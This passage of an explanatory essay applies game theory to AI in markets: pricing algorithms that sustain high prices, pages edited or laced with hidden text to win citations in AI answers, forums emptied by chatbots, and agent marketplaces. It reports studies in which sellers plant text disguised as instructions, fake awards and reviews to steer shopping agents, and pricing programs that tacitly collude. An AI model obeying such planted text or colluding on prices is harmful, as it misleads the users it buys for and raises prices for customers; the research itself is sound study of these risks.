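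Authorities could instead examine how an algorithm behaves. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a copy of the algorithm and test it in a replica of the market, with forced price cuts like those in the experiment. They could not test a human manager this way. For a language model, the test would have to include the seller's exact instructions, since rewording them can change the price.

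*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that looks for regret in a seller's records. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes the rounds where the seller charged it and checks whether another price would have earned more, with the rival's prices unchanged. In the coin-toss example, A passes. B fails because A charged 9.99 almost every day and B could have earned 9.98 a day instead of 2.45. Calvano's programs would also fail, because undercutting would have earned more in any single round. The paper shows that two sellers can keep prices high and both pass an easier test, which compares each seller's whole record with one fixed price, but they can't keep prices high and both pass this audit.

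This audit requires no proof of threats, intent or agreement, but it does require a good estimate of what customers would have bought at prices the seller never charged, and the seller will dispute that estimate. A firm could also fail the audit because its software is merely incompetent. The rule behind the audit would be a large change in the law. A petrol station owner can now legally match the higher price across the road and hope that it lasts, whereas the rule would in effect oblige firms to undercut their competitors whenever doing so would increase their immediate profit.

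A marketplace's operator can instead change the payoffs. If an online marketplace shows the cheaper shop more prominently, so that undercutting earns 22 instead of 16, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Showing sellers their competitors' prices only after a delay would also raise it, though it's hard to hide prices from sellers when every customer can see them. In Calvano's simulations, the change that reduced collusion most was having a competitor enter and leave at random, which cut the profit gain to below 60%. None of these changes would make high prices impossible when prices are set daily, because δ is then close to 1. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale also may not want prices to fall very far.

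## AI answers and the writers they draw on

People who ask an AI system a question often get an answer without visiting any of the websites it came from. Google shows an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages, above many of its search results, and many chatbots also search the web to answer questions. Readers want a good answer quickly, and the companies that provide the answers want readers to stay. Website owners want visits, which bring in advertising money and subscribers, and people who write on forums want replies and a reputation. Website owners are therefore in two games at once, competing with one another for citations and with the answer services for readers.

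### Editing pages for a language model

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing a page so that AI systems cite it more prominently. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, tested nine ways of doing this. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had it write an answer with citations. They measured a page's visibility by its share of the words in the answer, giving earlier sentences more weight. A language model then edited one of the five pages. Adding quotations raised that page's average visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of 41%. Repeating keywords from the question, an old tactic for ordinary search engines, lowered it to 17.7%.

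Some of these edits would help a human reader too, but others were gaming. In an article about robots at work, the editing model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade without a source.

The five pages can't all gain, because their shares add up to 100%. When every page added citations, the fifth search result more than doubled its visibility on average, while the top result lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as a chance for small websites to catch up. Websites that start out level have less to hope for. Suppose five equally good sites share 100 visits, an edited page attracts half as many again as an unedited one, and editing costs as much as 3 visits are worth. After that cost, each site is left with:

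| | A site that edits | A site that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **No site edits** | – | 20 |
| **One site edits** | 24 | 18 |
| **Four sites edit** | 18 | 14 |
| **All five edit** | 17 | – |

Each site does best by editing, whatever the others do, so all five edit and end up with 17 instead of 20. A consultant who tries the method on a single site can still truthfully report that its visits rose by about a third.

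In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as more sites edit their pages to be cited earlier in AI answers. They tried nine kinds of edit in six areas, including retail, video games and news. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations brought a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The most effective edit, a short summary for the model at the top of the page, moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average. Putting the product first among the documents the model read moved it up by 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking mattered far more. The small gains from editing shrank towards zero as all the sites adopted the same method.

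Puerto and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier study's because that study used word counts, and a page can take up more of an answer without appearing earlier in it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Aggarwal's gains were almost the same with and without the extra weight for early sentences. The two studies also used different models and questions.

Both used models that are now old, and editing methods have improved. *E-GEO* (2025) used a program to search for the best instructions for rewriting product pages. The program beat hand-written methods by a wide margin and found a strategy that worked on all five AI systems tested. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports gains that don't make the answers less useful. But according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most such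 research keeps the set of pages the model reads fixed. That research therefore leaves out the search stage, where Puerto and colleagues found the largest effect.

Some sites may go further and plant text meant to steer the model. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tried this on Bing and Perplexity with four competing product pages. When only one page manipulated the model, it did better, but when the others did the same, all the listings did worse. Unlike honest editing, which leaves the total number of citations unchanged, this prisoner's dilemma reduces the total the sites are competing for.

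Making manipulation fail more often may not be enough to stop it. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models manipulation as a repeated game and finds that capping its success rate does little to reduce the incentive to try it. One likely reason is that sites hold back partly for fear of retaliation, and a cap weakens the retaliation too. The paper suggests raising the cost of manipulation and rewarding sites with a long record of honesty. In *E-GEO*, instructing the AI system to flag questionable content was enough to put open manipulation at a disadvantage, and the rewriting program moved towards honest prose.

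### When a forum empties

The second game resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new link between two 90-minute routes lengthened every trip to 120 minutes, even though the link itself took no time to cross. A driver who goes back to an old route still needs 120 minutes, because everyone else is using the half of it that slows with traffic. If all the drivers ignored the link, each trip would take 90 minutes again, but any one driver could then cut the trip to 60 minutes by using it.

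Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, apply the idea to a chatbot that competes with a question-and-answer forum. A forum, unlike a road, gets better as more people use it. The chatbot gets worse as its training data age, until the company pays to retrain it. In each round, users choose between the two based on how useful each was in the previous round.

Suppose the forum is worth 1 per round to each user if everyone is there, and nothing if it is deserted. A freshly trained chatbot is worth 3, and this halves every round without retraining. Everyone moves to the chatbot, since 3 is more than 1. The next round it is worth only 1.5, then 0.75, but the forum is now empty and worth nothing, so nobody goes back. The company keeps all its users without retraining and has no reason to pay for it. The total benefit to each user is then:

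| | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forum only** | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| **Chatbot, never retrained** | 5.25 | 5.9 | 6 |
| **Chatbot, retrained every round** | 9 | 18 | 60 |

By the sixth round, users would have been better off if the chatbot had never existed. Over 20 rounds the price of anarchy is 60/6 = 10, and it grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

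This outcome requires the chatbot to start out better than the forum and later become worse than a full forum. The forum must also be useful only when many people use it, users must be unable to return together, and the company must be able to keep them even when the chatbot is out of date. In another example by Taitler and Ben-Porat, users choose less decisively, so some drift back to the forum as the chatbot ages. The company's most profitable plan is then to train in 7 of the 20 rounds, and users do better than with the forum alone.

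A regulator could therefore limit the time between training rounds. In the example above, five rounds without retraining are worth 5.8 to users, more than the 5 they would get from the forum, but six rounds are worth slightly less than the 6 they would get from the forum. To set the limit, the regulator would need to know how useful both services are and how users choose between them.

The model has one AI company and a forum that can't respond. Several companies now compete for the same users, and a rival with fresher data could win them over, so companies look less likely to neglect retraining deliberately than in the model. A more worrying assumption is that retraining restores the chatbot's full quality even when the forum is empty. If the fresh data have to come from the forum, a rule that forces companies to retrain won't help once people have stopped writing there.

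### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is Taitler and Ben-Porat's own example of such a forum. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public data:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
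| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

ChatGPT can't be the whole cause of Stack Overflow's decline. As Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, the number of questions peaked long before generative AI and had almost halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. To isolate ChatGPT's early effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. They estimated that it reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. Much better models have since come out, so this estimate is of little use in explaining the later collapse.

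*Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues that found fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but no effect on Reddit, a more general discussion site. Stack Overflow's loss may also be greater than the number of departures suggests. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that the most reputable were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

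Counts of new questions measure only part of a forum's use. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* notes that they leave out people who only read, and that the archive still holds about 24 million questions. A Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026), said that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. The company has an interest in this view because it sells AI developers licences to the archive. Its surveys, summarised in *A look back before we look forward* (2026), show that the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

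A stronger reply is that AI has replaced questions that nobody needed to ask again. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports on a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while those that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,670 a month. People seemed to be bringing the forum the problems AI couldn't yet solve. By September 2026, however, the total number of questions the site received each month was smaller than that increase.

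Programmers may still be better off. A model that can read a new software package's documentation and run code to test its answer doesn't need a forum post about every error. It has less information when the documentation is wrong, or when the useful fact is one a programmer learned from a failure at work. Counts of questions don't measure how often these cases occur.

### Clicks beside AI answers

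Websites that depend on advertising lose income when readers stop visiting. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 different Google searches in the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

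Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, which might have led to fewer clicks even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for such differences in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*. The gap remained, but they make no claim about cause.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how the overviews affect clicks. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. For two weeks, a browser extension hid AI Overviews from some of them and left the page unchanged for others. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of its members dropped out. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61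 for those who didn't, a drop of 38%. The two groups made the same number of searches and clicked on the same number of advertisements, so the experiment found no sign that Google shared the publishers' loss.

People who didn't see the overviews found searching just as easy and the results just as good. Two weeks on a desktop may be too short for people to notice a small convenience, but a large benefit should have shown up. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen give slightly higher figures and add that the remaining visitors stayed no longer on the sites they reached. This seems to contradict Google's claim that its overviews send websites better visitors.

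*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions before and after Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones, and by 4.82% in a similar comparison with French. Both estimates, from an October 2026 revision of the paper, are much lower than the 15% overall that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes for English Wikipedia. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole drop that the paper estimates came from there, American visits fell by 12% to 14%.

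Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study that found that comments on Reddit increased after Google introduced AI Overviews. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and the overviews often link to Reddit, so a site may gain from the overviews if they cite it heavily.

Interested parties have published figures on both sides. In mid-2025 Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, surveyed publishers and found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reports that click rates on informational searches without an AI Overview rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. That rate could have risen without any recovery in clicks if AI Overviews had taken over the searches that people were least likely to click on.

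### Opting out

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google uses their pages in AI Overviews, but a right to opt out may not help a publisher who uses it alone. In a hypothetical case, ten similar sites would each get 61 visits without an overview and 38 with one, including 3 from links inside it. A site that opts out alone loses those 3, and the overview still appears because Google can write it from the other nine. If all ten opted out, the overview would disappear and each would get 61 again. But the first to return could then supply the whole overview, collect all 30 visits from its links and end up with 65, so opting out together is not an equilibrium.

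Agarwal and Sen found that the loss of clicks was concentrated in searches where Google's AI overview came first. Placing the overview lower or making its links more prominent might therefore preserve more visits, but Google has little reason to do either voluntarily.

The European Commission is also examining AI Overviews, and publishers have filed complaints with European competition authorities. In the United States, Reddit's shareholders have sued Reddit, alleging that it played down the effect of Google's AI features on its traffic. Competition cases may depend on whether Google unfairly favours its own answers, and copyright cases may depend partly on whether an answer replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides evidence of replacement, but they stress that it doesn't establish a violation of competition or copyright law.

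### Paying for pages and posts

Websites could charge AI companies each time their software fetches a page, an arrangement called payment per crawl. If an article loses 10,000 visits a month worth 2 cents each, and AI companies fetch it 1,000 times, a price of 20 cents per fetch replaces the lost $200. But a company that stores the page can fetch it once and use it in any number of answers. If ten sites report the same fact, the company can also buy from the cheapest, which pushes the price towards zero. The charge therefore works best for information that nobody else has.

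Paying per citation ties payment more closely to use, but it gives sites another reason to game the citations. Agarwal and Sen add that it doesn't replace what a publisher gains from direct contact with readers, such as new subscribers. Licensing a whole archive doesn't replace those gains either, and it favours large publishers, who have more power to negotiate. When the archive is a forum, the licence pays the forum's owner, who may pass nothing on to the people who wrote the answers.

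Dividing the money among creators is a problem in itself. The picture agency Shutterstock shares its licensing income according to how much each contributor supplied. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that such a rule can encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-generated work. A fairer method, Data Shapley, pays for the difference each contribution makes to the model, but it often requires retraining the model on many subsets of the data, so it is practical only for a few large suppliers.

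Chaimanowong instead proposes a rule for platforms that host creators' work and can't tell human work from AI work. The platform pays a fixed bonus for every post whose ordinary revenue reaches a threshold. Creators can make a post by hand, which takes effort, or generate one with AI, free of charge but with little control over the result. Each post earns less as the number of posts of its kind grows.

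In one of Chaimanowong's examples, half the audience wants mainstream pictures and half wants niche ones, but only 15% of AI pictures are niche. A handmade picture costs 15 to produce, and any picture earns its creator 15 when supply matches demand. If everyone uses AI, a niche picture earns about 27 and an AI picture earns 14 on average. Someone who made a niche picture by hand would be left with 27 − 15 = 12, which is less than the average from using AI, so nobody makes one.

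Now the platform adds a bonus of 9.5 for pictures that earn at least 20.5. Some creators start making niche pictures by hand, which lowers the revenue of each niche picture to 20.5. A handmade niche picture then leaves its creator with 20.5 + 9.5 − 15 = 15. An AI picture also brings in 15 on average, because some AI pictures are niche and receive the bonus. Nobody gains by switching, and the share of niche pictures has risen from 15% to about 27%.

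For this equilibrium to exist, the threshold must lie above the 15 that a picture earns when supply matches demand and below the 27 that a niche picture earns when everyone uses AI. The bonus must also exactly offset the advantage of using AI over working by hand. If the bonus is larger, creators switch to making niche pictures by hand, revenue falls below the threshold and the bonus stops. Creators then return to AI, revenue rises and the cycle repeats. Chaimanowong argues informally that random differences in revenue would dampen this cycle on a real platform.

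A bonus is also not always in the platform's interest. If 20% of AI pictures are niche, the platform profits most by paying none and letting AI take over. The case for a bonus can be stronger over the long run. Chaimanowong simulated ten generations of AI, each trained on the posts from the one before. Without a bonus, the posts converged on a single style between the two that the audience wanted. The best bonus scheme tested prevented this and raised the platform's total profit by about 8%.

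A bonus based on revenue would reward popular clickbait but not a correct answer to a rare programming question. It also relies on a platform that profits from more varied work on its own site. An AI company that paid people to write on a public forum would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could train on the same posts.

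## Marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell

Besides answering a shopper's questions about moisturisers, an AI agent can choose one, haggle with the seller's agent over the price and pay for it. Buyers want the right product at a low price, sellers want sales, and the marketplace often takes a share of each sale.

Companies have begun to offer parts of these marketplaces. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. The same year, Google launched one protocol for agents to communicate with each other and another for them to make payments. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much agents buy from other agents in late 2026. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart noted in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (August 2026) that records of agents' real transactions were not public at scale. Almost all the evidence so far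 therefore comes from simulations and laboratory tests, plus one week of real trading among the staff of an AI company.

### Choosing an agent

Delegation creates two games. People first choose and instruct their agents, which then play against each other. Owners can't act once the agents start, so their main decision is which agent to use.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an invented example of two firms that negotiate a contract through agents. A strong model makes the deal more valuable but costs more than a cheap one. Firm B can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it bargain. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

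| | A: strong model | A: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **B: strong model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **B: cheap model** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **B: strong model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **B: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm A does best with the cheap model whatever B does, and B does best with the cheap model and the tool whatever A does. Each firm gets 3.90, but both would do better if they both used strong models and no tool.

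A firm may also struggle to tell which model will play well for it. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models against each other in five classic games. In the game of Chicken, where two players do badly if neither gives way, the middle-sized of three models from one family refused to give way in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger ones always gave way. Larger models earned only slightly more on average. One of the smallest did best in an auction because it always bid what the item was worth to it, which is the right strategy under that auction's rules. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may be more dependable. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models roughly matched equilibrium play in card games where weaker models lost.

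Releasing a new model can change a market's outcome even if nobody uses it. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, Alice and Bob choose from four models, and a regulator chooses the trading rules that give the fairest result. Alice's payoff is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it, and the regulator's fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990 for fairness, under which neither Alice nor Bob uses the new model. Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46.

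Shapira and colleagues compared more than 50,000 such releases, using records of 13 language models that bargained, traded and tried to persuade each other. In up to about 30% of the cases where one side gained and the other lost, the regulator had changed the rules because of a model that nobody went on to use. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made this more common, because it gave the regulator more ways to react to a release. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, for example, the share rose from 25% to 41%.

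### Phantom bookings

Trivedi and colleagues' story of phantom bookings shows how such a market could go wrong even if every agent works perfectly. The version below is a thought experiment with invented numbers.

Two restaurants on opposite sides of a city have 50 tables each, and 100 diners want to eat out. Dinner is worth 20 to a diner, being able to choose between the restaurants at the last minute adds 1, and arriving to find no table subtracts 10. If each diner's agent books one table, every diner eats and gets 20.

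An agent that books at both restaurants and cancels one booking at the last minute gets its diner 21. If every agent does this, the first 50 take all 100 tables, so the other 50 diners stay at home and half the tables are empty.

The restaurants see that half their bookings fall through, so each accepts 100 bookings for its 50 tables. Every diner now holds two bookings and picks one that evening, effectively at random. The diners rarely split evenly, so on an average evening about four of them arrive at one restaurant with a valid booking and find no table, while four tables stand empty at the other.

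Overbooking has repaired most of the damage, but diners now get about 19.8 each instead of 20. An agent that gave up its spare booking would leave its diner with only 18.8, so no agent does. The restaurants won't stop overbooking either. If a full table earns 30 and turning a diner away costs 20, a restaurant that accepted fewer bookings would lose more on empty tables than it saved by turning fewer diners away.

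The number of diners who use the same agent can matter. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats the language models that advise a population as the players, rather than the people themselves. It proves that if each model advises only one side of a game, such as the buyers, the equilibria are the same as if people played for themselves.

A model that advises people on both sides may act differently. Suppose diners meet in random pairs and play the earlier booking game, in which two honest diners get 3 each, two hoarders get 2 each, and a hoarder paired with an honest diner gets 4 while the honest diner gets 1. A model that advises 60% of diners and maximises their total payoff will tell them all to book one table, even if everyone else hoards. Its users then average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 if they hoard as well. But the other diners average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, so the model's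 users have a reason to leave it. If its share falls below half while everyone else hoards, its users do better in total by hoarding too, so it will advise them to do that.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents search for businesses, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several small open models.

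Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. The customer's payoff was

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $10 on average, buying them for $9 at the right restaurant is worth 20 − 9 = $11 to the customer. Buying them for $9 at a restaurant without music loses $9. Welfare was the sum of all the customers' payoffs.

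When the marketplace gave agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. Going from three results to a hundred reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

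The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though the smallest was 4.5 times, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. Accepting the first offer does harm only when a later one is better. The researchers suspect that it partly explains the trouble with long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

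A habit like this influences what sellers invest in. Suppose two restaurants can each afford either better food or a faster reply system, and 100 customers send agents. If both improve their food, they get 50 customers each. If only one buys the faster system, it answers first and gets 90. Both therefore buy the system and still get 50 each, but the food is no better than before. If agents compared the offers, a restaurant that alone improved its food would get the 90 customers, so both would improve their food.

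Some simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and some of the small open models often paid the manipulators. Better models have since replaced all of these. The simulated sellers never learned from their results, so the experiment shows which weaknesses sellers could exploit, but not how the market would change once they did.

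### Trading for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had.

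Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic didn't tell participants how the runs differed.

Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

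If both sides upgrade to Opus, these price effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. If Opus cost each side an extra dollar per deal, each would still gain by upgrading, whatever the other did. But if both upgraded, each would pay the extra dollar and the price would barely change. The extra deals could be a real benefit, or they could come at the expense of people with weaker agents. The all-Opus run that counted produced slightly fewer deals than the average of the four runs, so it is no evidence that better agents increase trade overall.

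People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance. People see the price their agent agreed to but not the price another agent would have got, so they may keep using an agent that negotiates poorly.

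In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. By contrast, in an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, people's personalities affected how their agents negotiated, through the instructions they wrote. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) recounts that outcomes in that second experiment also varied more when agents did the negotiating. Anthropic's participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Strangers with more money at stake might learn to write instructions that work.

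### Positions, badges and brands

An AI agent can't try a product before buying it, so it relies on proxies for quality such as ratings. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows, randomly varying the order, prices, ratings and labels. All three models were more likely to choose products in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, the price of a product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double without reducing its sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the price could rise by about 17%.

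Labels and ratings mattered too. These are the chances that each model would choose a product it otherwise chose 10% of the time:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and their position bias remained when they got a plain list of data instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products that hadn't changed.

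Human shoppers have biases too, but a seller can't test listings on them as cheaply. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. They ran 200 trials with the old text and 200 with the new. In a quarter of cases the product's share rose significantly, once by nearly 24 percentage points. If millions of people use the same model, wording that works in tests works on all their agents. The marketplace also benefits from the agents' position bias, because it can sell places in the top row. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates such a market, but it assumes that position matters about eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price, which won't be true of every agent.

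In those trials, only one seller at a time changed its text. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested what happens when competitors do the same. They asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the products were otherwise identical, the known brand won all 670 trials. A rating lead of less than a tenth of a star was enough for an unknown brand to win half the time. Invented claims of clinical evidence were also enough, with about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars.

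| Unknown brands that make the claims | Known brand's share of recommendations | Average share of each brand that makes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that unknown brands without the claims got nothing, as Chu and Hou report. Once every unknown brand makes the same claim, it no longer sets them apart, and the models go back to recommending the well-known brand. Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly, it is one only if making the claims has some downside for the unknown brands, because they got no recommendations when nobody made the claims.

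Real unknown brands may do better than made-up ones. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) asked six models for recommendations in a category without giving them a list of products. The models often left out large, established brands and showed little sign of a general bias towards popular ones. A famous name therefore seems to help most when products otherwise look the same.

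### Deadlines, deposits and identity

If agents accept the first offer, a marketplace could hold all the offers until a deadline and deliver them together, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test this. Sellers would then gain no advantage by replying faster. Hiding the offers from other sellers until the deadline would also stop a seller from seeing the best one and undercutting it by a cent. This works only if the marketplace controls the messages and the buyer can wait. The marketplace should also shuffle the offers, because an agent may prefer whichever is listed first. An agent that always took the first one would then be choosing at random, so batching helps buyers only if their agents compare offers.

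A deposit would deter phantom bookings. In the example, a spare table is worth at most 1 to a diner, so booking one would be pointless if each late cancellation lost a deposit of 1.50. Everyone would book one table and get 20 again, although a diner who cancelled late because of illness would also lose the deposit. A limit of one booking per person could do the same without charging anyone, but the restaurants would have to share their records and know which person each agent works for, since an agent could otherwise book under several names. Google's payment protocol already uses cryptographically signed mandates for agents' payments, and a booking system could require something similar.

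Reputation systems also need lasting identities, since a seller with bad reviews could otherwise open a new account. Marketplaces would have to check awards and clinical claims, because agents give them so much weight. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that agents may exploit loopholes that people would be unlikely to find, so rules for agents may have to be more strictly incentive-compatible than rules for people.

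### Mediators

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator, such as a platform or regulator, should influence which agents people deploy. If the mediator in their contract example banned the price tool, both firms would use cheap models, and their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. However, Firm B would lose slightly, and the ban requires a mediator that can control which tools agents use.

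A mediator can also promise a payment that it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. Ordinary language gives the firms 5 and 3, the fixed format gives them 3 and 5, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. The mediator promises the first firm 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second doesn't. The first firm would then get 4 instead of −2 from that mismatch, which is more than the 3 it would get by switching to the fixed format, so ordinary language is its best choice whatever the second firm does. The second firm expects this and uses ordinary language too, so the mediator pays nothing. This works only if both firms believe the promise and the mediator knows their payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that a badly designed intervention can do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

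In 2009, Monderer and Tennenholtz described another kind of mediator, one that plays for everyone who delegates to it. In the game between pairs of diners, it could publish a plan to book one table for each diner if both delegate, and several tables for the one who delegates if only one does. Two diners who delegate get 3 each. If one of them leaves to hoard, the mediator hoards for the other, and both get 2. Delegating is never worse than playing alone, so the diners don't have to trust each other, though they do have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

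*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators and other remedies with six language models in four games where self-interest works against cooperation. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. A score of 0 means everyone acted selfishly, and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which people switched to the models that earned the most.

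| Rule | All six models equally common | After people switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, mediators, contracts, repeated play and the more detailed form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation. In practice, reputation worked least well of the four, and it became less effective when agents had more information about the past. This matters for marketplaces, where strangers trade once and rely on reviews. Repeated play would require the same partners to meet again, and contracts would require someone to enforce the payments.

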